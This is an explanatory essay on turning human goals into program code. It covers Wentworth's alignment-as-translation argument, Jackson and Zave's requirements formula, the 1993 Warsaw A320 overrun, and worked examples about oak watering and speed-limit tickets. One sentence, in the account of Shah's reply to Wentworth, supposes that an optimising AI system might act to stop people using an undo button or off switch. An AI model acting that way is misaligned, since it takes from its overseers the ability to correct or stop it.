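# Translating human goals into program code by hand: how it is done, how it fails and what it costs

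## What it means to translate a goal into code

A computer program begins with something a person wants and ends as a list of instructions that a machine can execute. The person may want a lift to arrive when someone calls it, or a theatre to sell each seat only once. The machine copies numbers within its memory, adds them, compares them, and moves to one instruction or another depending on the result. For most of the history of computing, people have worked out for themselves which of these operations would make the lift arrive or keep a seat from being sold twice.

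In translation by hand, a person works out which low-level specification or code would achieve a high-level goal. *High-level* means closer to human concepts, and *low-level* means closer to machine states or physical detail. These terms are relative, so the programming language Python is high-level compared with the numeric codes that a processor executes but low-level compared with the sentence "don't sell the same seat twice".

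Programmers have translated goals into code by hand for decades, and the practice has since come up in debates about AI. In *Alignment as Translation*, Wentworth (2020) described it as the default approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. His argument is easier to follow after seeing how the translation works in ordinary software.

### From a goal to machine instructions

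*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) works through the example of a lift in some detail. A *goal* is what a person wants to be true of the world, in that person's own terms. A visitor in the lobby, for example, wants to get to the second floor without a long wait. A *requirement* is a goal written down as a condition on the world outside the computer, and it need not mention the computer at all. One requirement for the lift is that when somebody presses the button at a floor, the lift comes to that floor and stops. Jackson calls the relevant part of the outside world the *environment*, which here includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers.

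The computer cannot act on the requirement directly, because it can neither sense nor set the lift car's position directly. It is connected only to the motor switch and to sensors that turn on when the car is near a floor. A *specification* is a condition that refers only to events and states the computer can sense or control, and is precise enough to program from. For a trip up to the second floor, the specification would be roughly to set the motor's direction to "up", switch the motor on, wait until the second-floor sensor turns on, and then switch the motor off.

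In Jackson's example, the specification requires the program to switch off the motor when a sensor detects the rising car 8.25 inches below the second floor. The car then travels another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch short, close enough for the visitor to step out. The 8.25-inch and 8-inch figures are *environment assumptions*, claims about how the world behaves that must be true for the specification to achieve the requirement. If a worn brake let the car coast for 14 inches, a program that followed the specification perfectly would still leave it almost six inches too high.

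The words in these descriptions must also be tied to the world. A *ground term* refers directly to something that people can recognise reliably, and other terms are defined using ground terms. Jackson illustrates this with biological families, where "male", "female" and "parent" are enough to define "aunt", "grand-daughter" and "second cousin".

Mistakes can enter at any step between the goal and the code. A *defect* is a fault in a specification or program that can make it behave wrongly. *Verification* means checking that a program meets its specification, and *validation* means checking that the result is what people wanted. A lift can pass verification but fail validation. Jackson describes failures in which the hardware works and the software satisfies its specification, but nobody intended the outcome. The *intent gap* is the difference between what a user meant and what the program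 does.

Once there is a specification, a programmer writes *source code*, the text of the program in a language such as Python or C. A computer directly executes only machine code (Hovemeyer, 2023, *Machine-level program representation*), so other software is needed to run the program. A compiler translates source code into machine code, while an interpreter reads the program and carries out the computation itself.

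Python's usual implementation combines the two. According to Python's glossary, it first translates the source code into *bytecode*, an intermediate language, and a program called a virtual machine then runs the machine code that corresponds to each bytecode instruction. Python's `dis` module prints the bytecode for a piece of source code. The table shows the result for the statement `if b == 0:` in Python 3.14. The "stack" is a pile of values that instructions add to and take from.

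| Bytecode instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| LOAD_FAST_BORROW (b) | Puts the value of `b` on top of the stack |
| LOAD_SMALL_INT (0) | Puts the number 0 on top of that |
| COMPARE_OP (==) | Takes both off, compares them, and puts back "true" or "false" |
| POP_JUMP_IF_FALSE | Takes the answer off and, if it is "false", skips the lines that depend on the condition |
| NOT_TAKEN | Leaves the data alone; helps monitoring tools record which way the program went |

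The statement comes from a worked example in *A Deep Dive into Python Bytecode*, a programmer's tutorial, where `b` is a divisor and the test prevents division by zero. In a lift program, `b` could instead hold the state of the second-floor sensor, with 0 meaning "off". The five instructions would be the same, and only the programmer's choice of what to store in `b` would connect them to a lift.

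Machine code is another step down. Dive into Systems' *Diving into Assembly* gives the textbook example of a function in the language C whose only working line is `return a + 2`. Without optimisation, the compiler turns the function into seven machine instructions, fifteen bytes in all. Two of them do the sum. The first copies `a` from memory into a *register*, a small storage unit on the processor, and the second adds 2 to it. In machine code, the addition is the three bytes `83 c0 02`. In *assembly code*, a readable form of machine code with one line per instruction, it is `add $0x2,%eax`, where `%eax` names the register. A program may treat a register's contents as a quantity or as a memory address, but the bits are the same either way.

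A goal becomes a requirement, then a specification, then source code, and finally machine instructions. Software has long handled the last step. A compiler will translate `return a + 2` into machine instructions even if the programmer should have added 3.

### Why cheaper computing would not remove the problem

Wentworth argues that even the best possible computers would not remove the need to translate goals into code. They might make the work easier, since a lift controller with cameras and a fast processor has far more information to use than one with a few switches.

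Wentworth starts from the economic limits on software, which are computing power (processing speed and memory) and information (sensors and data). Both are getting cheaper, and he argues that as their prices approach zero, software approaches omniscience. It would have a *world model*, the set of objects, categories and causes that a person or an AI system uses to represent the world, detailed down to the microscopic level. It could run any query on this model, and its predictions would be almost perfect apart from quantum noise. Wentworth adds that none of this requires artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's), since special-purpose programs move in the same direction as computing and data get cheaper.

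Wentworth thinks that with unlimited computing power, the bottleneck would be the interface, some way for people to specify what they want. If somebody asks the all-knowing model about a cat, the model can predict both the vibrations in the air when the person says the word and the cells and molecules that make up the animal, but it need not contain anything that connects the two. It also need not have built-in categories such as "tree", "rock" or "human", which would only make its predictions worse, since it could follow the parts individually. But people's wants are nearly all about things like cats and trees, so the structure of the most accurate model generally doesn't match the structure of what people want, and someone or something has to translate between them. Wentworth calls this the central problem of alignment.

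Jackson imagines a customer with an unusual requirement for a lift, which is that it should cancel a passenger's request if the passenger gets out before reaching the requested floor. No program can do this with conventional equipment, because the buttons and sensors do not detect who pressed which button or who left. Wentworth's perfect information would remove that obstacle by covering every particle in the building. But somebody would still have to say which particles make up a passenger, and what has to happen to them before the passenger counts as having left.

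A reader of *Alignment as Translation* objected that an AI system would more likely learn a model with entities at many levels, as people do. Wentworth agreed that systems with limited computing power and information often will. But a system's high-level categories make translation easier only to the extent that they resemble human ones, and he saw no reason to expect a resemblance except where the low-level structure of the world determines the categories. He thought that studying how human concepts relate to that structure would also show when to expect a match.

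Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for the Alignment Newsletter in April 2020, liked the view but was unsure about the word "central". He thought it important that an AI system is optimising for something. If bad translation were the main source of risk, he would prefer to add an undo button or an off switch, but an optimising system might act to prevent people from using one. Wentworth replied that optimisation is sufficient to make a system dangerous but not necessary, since a nuclear silo with a confusing interface is dangerous even though it doesn't optimise anything.

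They disagreed mainly about rare cases. Shah argued that making AI systems act slowly and reversibly would eliminate about 95% of the problems. Wentworth expected that eliminating 95% of the problems would deliver less than 10% of the value, maybe less than 1%, because most of the value lies in the unusual cases that remain. Neither offered measurements, and Wentworth based the economic side of his claim mostly on experience of trying to automate things in industry. Shah shared the intuition that the unusual cases matter most, but hoped that people could keep working through them with the help of the AI systems they had already built.

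### The default, in which humans translate

Wentworth describes work that programmers already do. Without some scalable way to build high-level world models out of low-level ones, he writes, people constantly have to translate what they want into low-level specifications by hand. (He uses "specification" more loosely than Jackson does, to mean roughly anything exact enough for a machine to use.) He says this translation takes a great deal of intellectual labour and is error-prone. He also argues that high-level programming languages have not changed its basic character, because they are "much more structurally similar to assembly code than to human world-models". His example is that Python has no built-in concept of an oak tree.

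He points to programming in assembly code to show that the translation is laborious and error-prone, and he regards it as an actual instance of the translation, not just an analogy. He gives no figures for the labour or the errors. The work could also be slow without producing many errors, if the people doing it are careful. And a language might resemble assembly code in structure but still save its users most of the effort, if most of that effort used to go on registers and memory addresses.

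Wentworth compares the default, programming by hand, to translating English into Korean by hand. English is the goals as people think of them, Korean is the low-level specification, and the programmer is the translator, who has to know both languages. Each new page has to be translated by hand too. Better tools for programmers would be like a dictionary and a grammar-checker for the translator. Wentworth concedes that the analogy is imperfect here, because anyone with an English-Korean dictionary would already be most of the way to automatic translation, and nobody has the equivalent for goals and code. The comparison also makes the programmer's job look easier than it is. Korean has a word for "tree", and Korean speakers have seen trees. A translator who gets a sentence slightly wrong can often count on the reader to guess what was meant, whereas a processor executes the instruction as written.

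Wentworth considers four alternatives to the default: better tools for human translators, software that generalises from examples, incentives that reward a system when it happens to translate correctly, and an AI system that does the translating. He expected the AI system to win out eventually, although someone would first have to communicate to it that its task was to translate.

Since 2020, AI systems have taken over much of the writing of new code, often from requests in ordinary English, so the "default" of that year needs re-examining. Programmers usually translated a goal all the way into source code themselves, but now they may write a paragraph of English and leave the rest to a model. How much work and how many errors this removes depends on which steps of the translation were hard.

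## From a wish about the world to a specification for the machine

Somebody has to turn a requirement into a specification before a programmer can write any code, and code that follows the specification perfectly will reproduce any mistake in it. Michael Jackson, the London consultant behind the lift example, and Pamela Zave, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed an account of this step in the 1990s that many courses now teach. Zave later recalled that they felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they better understood some basic matters, including what it means to control something. She sums up their answer by saying that, for requirements, "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

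### What the machine shares with the world

Jackson uses the word *machine* for a computer together with the software that fits it for one job. A requirement concerns the world outside the machine. The machine and that world interact only through *shared phenomena*, which are events and states that belong to both. The lift's motor coming on is an event in both the motor switch and the machine, even if the programmer and the switch's manufacturer have different names for it. Similarly, "the second-floor sensor is on" describes both a device in the lift shaft and a bit in the computer's memory.

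Most of what people care about lies outside this overlap. When a passenger gives up waiting and walks off, nothing in the machine corresponds to that event. The machine also controls only some of the phenomena it shares with the world. It controls the motor switch, but it has to wait for the car's movement to change the sensor.

A machine can still bring about things that it cannot touch, because the world has its own chains of cause and effect. Jackson lists four properties of the lift:

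- If the motor comes on with its direction set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The shaft allows the car to move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
- The up-sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- If the motor goes off while it is raising the car, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

With these properties, the program described earlier (motor on, wait for the sensor, motor off) stops the car within a quarter of an inch of the floor. The machine couldn't confirm this from the sensor alone, because the sensor stays on over a range of 8.5 inches. A car that stopped 4 inches too low would produce the same reading as one that stopped correctly. Someone who knows the lift has to supply the stopping distance.

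### The formula

Jackson writes the relationship between the world, the machine and the wish as

E, S ⊢ R

*E* stands for the environment assumptions, such as the four properties of the lift. *S* is the specification, a condition on the shared phenomena that the machine must make true. *R* is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that *R* can be deduced from *E* and *S* together. Courses at the University of Waterloo call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

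In the lift example, S requires the machine to set the direction to "up" and switch on the motor. E implies that the car then begins to rise, that it moves straight up the shaft, and that the sensor turns on when the car is 8.25 inches below the second floor. S requires the machine to switch off the motor at that point. E implies that the car then travels another 8 inches and halts, which satisfies R to within a quarter of an inch.

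Jackson insists that this relationship is an *entailment*, not an implication. An entailment requires that R follow from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment, whereas the implication "if E and S are true, then R is true" might hold only because of some fact that nobody has written down. Suppose an engineer left the stopping distance out of E. In a building where the car does coast for 8 inches, the implication would still be true, but someone would have to check the building to know that. An engineer trying to prove the entailment would get stuck at the point where the motor goes off, and would have to add the stopping distance to E, where other people could question it.

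The three letters also differ in grammatical mood. E is in the *indicative* mood, which states facts, and R and S are in the *optative* mood, which expresses wishes. The same sentence can be read in either mood. "The car halts within 8 inches" could be a fact about the existing brake, which the programmer may rely on, or a demand for a better brake. If a document doesn't make clear which it is, the programmer may rely on a brake that nobody has installed.

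Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, gives a practical reason for keeping facts and wishes apart. People can negotiate over a wish, weaken it or find an alternative, but they can't negotiate over a fact. He also adds a condition that the statements on the left of the formula must be consistent with each other. This matters because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

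E has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, which may differ from the world the engineers studied. A new lift that cuts waiting times might draw people off the stairs, so an assumption about passenger numbers would have to include them. Jackson says such changes can be very hard to predict, and gives traffic patterns and human habits as notorious cases.

A programmer must be able to implement the specification S without knowing about the environment. Jackson allows two basic forms of instruction. One requires the machine to bring about an event *e* before a deadline if a condition *c* holds, and the other forbids *e* for as long as *c* holds. The condition *c* may depend only on the history of shared phenomena, and the machine must control *e*. A programmer who has never seen a lift could then write the controller, but would have no way to notice that the brake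 needs 14 inches, because the specification mentions only a sensor and a switch.

Some requirements have no specification. For example, a lift may be required to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. This requirement is easy to state exactly, but no facts in E connect the buttons and sensors to a passenger's identity, so no S will yield R. Jackson calls the remedy *environment engineering* and treats it as a different job from software development. In *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) considers adding sensors to a lift to detect whether anyone is inside or waiting. The sensors would turn private facts about the world into shared phenomena, but he warns that their cost and poor accuracy might outweigh the benefit.

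### Getting people into a zoo

In the lift example, the specification is fairly obvious once the facts are known. Jackson and Zave (1995) work through a harder case in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*. A zoo has bought a turnstile with a coin slot and needs software to control it. There are five kinds of event: a visitor pushes the barrier partway round (Push), the barrier turns the rest of the way and lets the visitor in (Enter), a valid coin goes into the slot (Coin), and the turnstile receives a signal to lock (Lock) or unlock (Unlock). The machine shares all of these except Enter, and it controls only Lock and Unlock.

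The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. Jackson and Zave write this requirement as a rule that the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. The rule doesn't require exactly one entry after each coin, because a teacher may need to pay for a whole class at once.

This is still not a specification. A specification may mention only what is shared with the machine and constrain only what the machine directly controls, and its conditions may not depend on the future. The zoo's rule fails because the machine receives no signal when somebody enters and cannot make anyone insert a coin.

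Two facts about the turnstile make it possible to turn the requirement into instructions for the machine. A visitor cannot enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. So if pushes never exceed coins, entries can't either. The machine can count both pushes and coins, and keep the barrier locked whenever the two counts are equal. It has time to send the signal because the next visitor cannot push until the last one has entered. The requirement was about entering the zoo, but the instructions no longer mention it.

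The zoo's other requirement is that anyone who has paid should be able to enter. Jackson and Zave point out that no machine could guarantee this, since other visitors or a police cordon might block the way. They settle for a weaker but sensible requirement, that the machine itself will not prevent entry.

Someone also has to choose which goal to start from. Jackson and Zave ask whether the requirement is really about a turnstile, admitting visitors, or the zoo's profits. If it is about profits, the developers might legitimately recommend free entry or selling the land. Listing the five events commits everyone to the turnstile, and the formula cannot be used to check whether that was the right choice.

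### What counts as a flight

The deduction depends on how clearly its terms are defined. A *designation* pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising the thing it refers to. Jackson uses the term "mother" to show how much care this takes. The rule "x is the mother of y" leaves it unclear whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count. "Natural mother" is unclear in cases of surrogacy. "Genetic mother" works better, though he can imagine a future in which a child inherits genes from more than one mother. A rule only has to be clear enough for the place where the system will operate, so "b is a bird" may do for a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution.

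An ordinary noun may not be reliable enough to serve as a ground term. Jackson considers the word "flight" in a system that manages airline services. He asks whether a cancelled flight is a flight, whether one flight can have two legs flown by different planes, whether two flights can be combined in one, and whether two planes can fly a busy shuttle flight at the same time. These questions have no clear answers, so he concludes that "flight" should not be a ground term in that system.

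He starts instead with planes, take-offs and landings, which people can tell apart without much argument. He uses these to define a *trip* as a take-off and the next landing by the same plane, so a cancelled flight produces no trips and a flight in two legs produces two. This gives the programmer something definite to count, but it doesn't settle what the airline owes a passenger who bought a ticket for a "flight". Somebody who knows the business would have to work that out separately.

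Jackson traces part of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant to a missing designation. An indicator light on a control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open. The light was responding to whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. With no explicit rule for what "shut" meant, he argues, it was easy to make the mistake of wiring the light to the magnet.

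### Nine seconds at Warsaw

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. It ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire. One of the pilots and one passenger died.

The A320 had three ways to slow down on a runway. *Ground spoilers* are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the ground. *Thrust reversers* redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Reverse thrust is especially dangerous in the air, as Easterbrook notes, so the aircraft's systems needed some way to distinguish flying from rolling along a runway. No sensor detects "on the ground" as such. The Polish investigators listed the conditions that stood in for it:

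| Device | Condition for it to work once selected |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes, in their primary mode | Wheel speed on both landing gears above 80% of a reference speed calculated by the brake computer |

A shock absorber compressed only under a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The crew could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency.

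The investigators used the flight recorder to follow the landing second by second. Distances are from the start of the runway, which was 2,800 metres long.

| Time (UTC) | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | Right main gear touches down, at a ground speed of 170 knots |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | Nose gear touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | Pilot has the reverser levers at full |
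| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | Left main gear registers contact |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | Spoilers reach full extension |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Reversers reach full effect |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 15:34:22 | 2,890 m | Aircraft hits the embankment |

The pilot also tried the wheel brakes just after the right gear touched down, found that they did not work, and asked the other pilot to help. The brakes began to work about four seconds after the left gear registered contact. The aircraft used up 755 metres of runway in the nine seconds between the right gear's contact and the left's. The investigators' summary in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* attributes the delay to a very light touchdown that did not compress the left leg enough for the computer to register a landing.

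The touchdown was light because the wings were still carrying most of the aircraft's weight. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, modelled the accident from the official report and his own estimates of some aerodynamic values. He had previously been connected with Airbus, but says he reached his results independently. The aircraft weighed nearly 59 tonnes. Leyman estimated that at 149 knots, its airspeed when the nose gear came down, the wings were carrying 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the ground. Compressing both shock absorbers required at least 12.6 tonnes. He calculated that even with the wings level, the spoilers and reversers would have been delayed about four seconds while the aircraft slowed down.

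The wheel-speed condition might have released the spoilers sooner. Leyman thinks it failed because of *aquaplaning*, in which tyres ride up on a layer of water and spin too slowly. For part of the nine seconds, the left wheels were not on the runway.

In Jackson's terms, the logic for the spoilers and reversers comes out roughly like this:

- **R:** When the pilots select the spoilers and reversers, these work as soon as the aircraft is on the runway, and they stay locked in flight.
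- **S:** If selected, the spoilers extend only when both shock absorbers are compressed or the wheels on both main gears are turning faster than 72 knots. If selected, the reversers deploy only when both shock absorbers are compressed. When its condition is met, each device operates at once.
- **E, in flight:** The shock absorbers are not both compressed, and the main wheels are not turning faster than 72 knots.
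- **E, on the runway:** As soon as the aircraft lands, its weight compresses both shock absorbers.

R follows logically from these statements. At Warsaw, the assumption about flight held, but the assumption about the runway was false for nine seconds. The spoilers alone needed only a weaker assumption, that landing either compresses both shock absorbers or spins up both sets of wheels, but that was false too. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers stayed locked as S required.

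S is easy to loosen, but a looser condition makes the assumption about flight harder to guarantee. Leyman mentions that the larger Airbus A330 and A340 needed only one main gear and the nose gear on the ground. That condition would have started the braking sooner at Warsaw. But two pairs of false signals, from the nose gear and either main gear, could then unlock the devices in the air, instead of only one pair.

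Textbook versions of the accident are usually simpler. In an example Easterbrook takes from Jackson, reverse thrust works if and only if sensors detect that the wheels are turning, and the false assumption is that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. Van Lamsweerde gives the same assumption and blames aquaplaning. By the investigators' account, the reversers didn't depend on wheel speed at all, though the example still illustrates the formula well. Leyman and teaching slides from Carnegie Mellon University do give a wheel-speed condition for reverse thrust, and Leyman's version requires only one main gear on the ground. The investigators' description is more specific and treats the spoilers and reversers separately.

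The pilots' manual was even vaguer. *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, by Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, reproduces its entry for the ground spoilers, which extend "at MLG touch down" (MLG is the main landing gear). Ladkin separates the actual touchdown from the *sensed* touchdown, and lists only the sensed one among the variables the braking system used. A pilot who felt the right wheels hit the runway might reasonably have thought that the aircraft had touched down. The investigators believed that this crew had that false impression.

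### The crew, the wind and the runway

The official investigators attributed the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions after hearing about *windshear*, a sudden change of wind, on the approach. They added that design features of the aircraft had limited the use of the brakes, and that the operations manual contained too little about how extra speed lengthens a landing.

The control tower had reported a wind that would have been mostly a headwind, but the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots as it began to touch down. The limit was 10. The controllers were getting wind information late, but a cockpit display showed the tailwind, and the crew talked about the changing wind. They had added speed as a precaution, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, and they crossed the start of the runway faster still. They also banked the aircraft to counter a crosswind, so it landed on one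 leg. The investigators thought the crew could and should have abandoned the landing and tried again.

The pairing of the pilots may have contributed. According to the University of Bielefeld, the captain was returning to duty after an illness, and a senior training captain was monitoring his flying. The investigators thought the training captain had given him too much independence.

Several millimetres of water may have covered parts of the runway, and three of the tyres had worn treads. The embankment stood about 90 metres beyond the end of the runway, and the published information about the airport did not mention it.

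Leyman used his model to see how much each of these factors mattered. He estimated that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop and had 2,830 available, slightly more than the investigators' figure of 2,800. With nothing else changed, it would have needed 2,745 metres if the spoilers and brakes had come on without delay, about 2,350 without aquaplaning, and 2,225 if the crew had kept to Lufthansa's limits for airspeed and tailwind. (His discussion gives 2,510 metres for different braking logic, but in his table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning.) So any one of the three changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway, though the braking logic alone would have done so by only 85 metres. Leyman saw no point in trying to isolate a single cause.

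He also estimated that the assumption about the runway held, and the logic would work, at speeds up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add at most 15 knots, which left a margin of 8. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left a margin of 3 knots in gusty winds that might reach 30. The crew were about 29 knots over the normal speed when they were 50 feet above the runway. Van Lamsweerde calls an assumption about how people will behave an *expectation*, and says it may need to be enforced separately, for instance through written procedures. Here those procedures were Lufthansa's, which left a smaller margin than Airbus's.

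The repairs seem to have been aimed mostly at E, the assumption that landing compresses the shock absorbers. Leyman had heard informally that Lufthansa recommended using less than full flap in extreme weather, and that Airbus later added logic to partially reduce lift as soon as the aircraft touched down. Both changes would put more weight on the wheels and so compress the shock absorbers.

### Looking for the false assumption beforehand

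In *Requirements, Behaviours and Software Engineering*, Jackson (2015) later gave more attention to the limits within which an assumption holds. A lift motor's behaviour depends on its construction, but also on the temperature, its maintenance and how hard it is working. He calls the range of conditions a system must handle its *operating envelope*. Developers can restrict the envelope by stipulating normal use, or divide it into regions and specify different behaviour for each. They always have to restrict it somewhere, as Jackson does in his zoo turnstile example with the assumption "No sumo wrestlers".

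Van Lamsweerde describes a more systematic search, called *obstacle analysis*, in which an engineer takes an assumption and looks for circumstances that would make it false. In his example, a car releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator to start moving. Air conditioning can also speed up the engine, so on a hot day the handbrake might release while the driver wants to stay parked. Once the designers notice this, they can add an exception for the air conditioning or give the driver a button.

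For Warsaw, the same search would look for ways an aircraft could be on the runway without both shock absorbers compressed. Excess speed, a one-legged landing and standing water are all plausible causes. But the search has no natural end. Easterbrook wonders about mice that stow away in the wheel compartment and use the wheels for exercise during the flight. He advises judging how risky each circumstance is, then deciding whether the specification should handle it.

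## From a specification to code: how programmers fill the gaps

Even a specification that is exact about every sensor and switch can leave the programmer with plenty to decide. Many programmers get only a sentence or two from somebody who knows what they want, and work out the specification and the code together.

"Tell the crew which young oak trees need water this week" is an instruction of this kind. A foreman who has looked after trees for years could act on it straight away. A programmer has to choose how to represent a tree as data, break the task into steps, set thresholds for words such as "young", and decide how to handle cases nobody mentioned.

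### Which oaks to water

Suppose a city parks department keeps a record of every tree it looks after, and has buried moisture sensors beside some of them. A programmer might represent one tree like this:

```python
{"id": 412, "genus": "Quercus",
 "planted": date(2025, 3, 14), "soil_moisture": 17.5}
```

This is a Python *dictionary*, a set of labelled values. It holds the tree's number, its genus (*Quercus*, the oaks), its planting date and the percentage of the soil's volume that is water. It leaves out whether the leaves have wilted, whether the tree stands in shade and whether a neighbour's sprinkler reaches it, all of which a person standing beside the tree could see. The programmer could add a label for each, but somebody would then have to collect the values for every tree and keep them up to date.

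The program itself can be short:

```python
from datetime import timedelta

def trees_to_water(trees, today):
    to_water = []
    for tree in trees:
        if tree["genus"] != "Quercus":
            continue
        if today - tree["planted"] > timedelta(days=3 * 365):
            continue
        moisture = tree["soil_moisture"]
        if moisture is None or moisture < 20:
            to_water.append(tree["id"])
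    return to_water
```

The program goes through the trees one at a time. `continue` skips to the next tree, so the program drops every tree that isn't an oak and then every oak planted more than three years ago. It lists a remaining oak if the soil moisture is below 20%, or if there is no reading, which Python represents as `None`. The three years and the 20% are made up for this example, but a programmer in a hurry might also make up such numbers.

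| Words in the request | Decision in the code | What the decision loses |
|---|---|---|
| "oak trees" | The recorded genus is exactly `Quercus` | Differences between species; any oak with a typing error in its record |
| "young" | Planted in the last 1,095 days | The tree's age when planted; how well its roots have taken |
| "need water" | Soil moisture below 20% | The type of soil; the condition of the tree |
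| "this week" | The recorded moisture on the day the program runs | The age of the reading; rain due later in the week |
| "tell the crew" | A list of numbers, in the order of the records | Where the trees are; which are most urgent; how many the crew can reach |
| (nothing) | An oak with no reading goes on the list | The difference between dry soil and a missing sensor |

The 20% threshold is probably the worst of these losses, because sandy soil at 20% is wet, whereas roots in heavy clay at 20% may be able to extract hardly any water. The program would therefore tend to send the crew to clay sites too late and sandy sites too early. It would also treat a tree at 19.9% as needing water and one at 20.1% as fine for another week, although no gardener would treat them differently.

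The request doesn't mention missing readings. The programmer chose to water when in doubt, and could have made the opposite choice by changing one line to `if moisture is not None and moisture < 20`. Both versions are reasonable readings of the request. The parks department can judge better than the programmer whether to risk wasted trips by watering or dead trees by not watering. The answer might also depend on how many readings are missing. If a radio mast fails and 400 sensors stop reporting, the cautious version could add 400 trees to the list and make it hard to find the few that are really dry.

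There are also cases that the programmer didn't notice. A city's records will probably include old oaks with no planting date. Subtracting `None` from today's date raises an error in Python, so one such oak, which may not even need watering, stops the program and leaves the crew with no list. The department may also have entered saplings before planting them. A tree due to be planted next month has a negative age, which is less than three years, and no sensor yet, so the program puts it on the list and the crew drives out to water a tree that isn't there.

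The programmer could ask the department about each decision, but even this eleven-line function contains at least eight, including two that the programmer made by accident. The department may not have answers ready either, because its staff could judge a tree by looking at it and have never had to name a percentage.

### What the code leaves out

In *Towards a Theory of the Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1983), Ruven Brooks described programming as building a chain of mappings between knowledge domains, each with its own objects, properties and relations. The chain starts in the domain of the problem and ends in the programming language, usually with other domains in between. For the oaks, it might start with trees, drought and a crew with a truck, pass through soil science, then records and thresholds, and end with Python's dictionaries and comparisons.

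Someone who reads the program later has to rebuild the chain. Brooks thought readers do this largely by guessing what the program is for and then looking in the code for signs that they are right. Good names help a lot. A reader of the oak program can easily tell that it compares soil moisture with 20. But the reason for choosing 20 comes from soil science, and the file won't include it unless the programmer explained it in a comment.

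In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their *theory*, and that the code and documents are secondary. Programmers who have this theory can explain how the program relates to the real-world activities it supports, justify why each part is the way it is, and work out how to change it when somebody wants something new.

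In one of Naur's examples, the group that wrote a compiler handed it to a second group, which wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full program text, the documentation and personal advice from the first group. Even so, it repeatedly proposed patches that would have spoiled the design, in places where the first group could immediately see a simple solution within the existing structure. Naur argued from a few cases he knew, not from a controlled study, but the difficulty is easy to recognise in the oak program. If the department asks for birches too, anyone can add the genus name, but only somebody who knows where the three years and the 20% came from can judge whether they suit a birch.

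John Pane and Brad Myers, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how people who don't program would state a task. In *Studying the Language and Structure in Non-Programmers' Solutions to Programming Problems* (2001), written with Chotirat Ratanamahatana, they showed children scenes from the game Pac-Man and asked how they would tell a computer to produce them. The children mostly described what should happen when some event occurs, such as Pac-Man running into a ghost, instead of giving a sequence of steps. In a second study, adults and children described operations on tables of data. They tended to apply an operation to a whole group at once, where a programmer would often write a loop, and they often used "then" to mean "next" rather than "in that case".

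The request about the oaks also names a group of trees without mentioning going through them one by one. Language designers can close this part of the gap. Python already lets a programmer replace the loop with a single expression that reads more like a description of the group, though the expression would still need a number for "dry".

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A programmer has to decide what vague terms like "young" and "need water" mean. A speed limit looks far more definite, since it involves comparing the number on the speedometer with the number on the sign. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this by having 52 programmers automate speed limit enforcement.

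The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They received speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and data on realistic speed limits for the route. Each had two weeks to write a program that would find violations and issue mock tickets. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They gave another group a carefully written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed, and also explained it aloud.

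The programmers worked independently, and their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor sample above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog. The four researchers, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, later wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that, at the upper end, a typical driver could receive over 500 tickets in an hour, or about one every seven seconds. On any given day, at most two police cars were waiting along the route, and often there were none.

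Much of the range comes from how programmers count offences, a question that a traffic officer rarely faces. An officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, but a car's computer produces a stream of readings, and the law doesn't specify how many offences they add up to. Suppose the sensor records the speed once a second, and a car spends a minute at 58 miles per hour in a 55 zone, except for one second in the middle when it drops to 55. A program that tickets every sample above the limit issues 59 tickets. A program that treats each unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence issues two, because the dip splits the minute. A program with a tolerance of 5 miles per hour issues none. A programmer could sensibly defend any of the three.

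The groups had different instructions, so the range of results overstates how much people differ when they read the same instruction. A student who had to follow the letter of the law would issue more tickets than one who felt free to ignore small excesses. The students also had no legal training. But even somebody who wants to follow the letter of the law still has to choose between issuing two tickets and 59.

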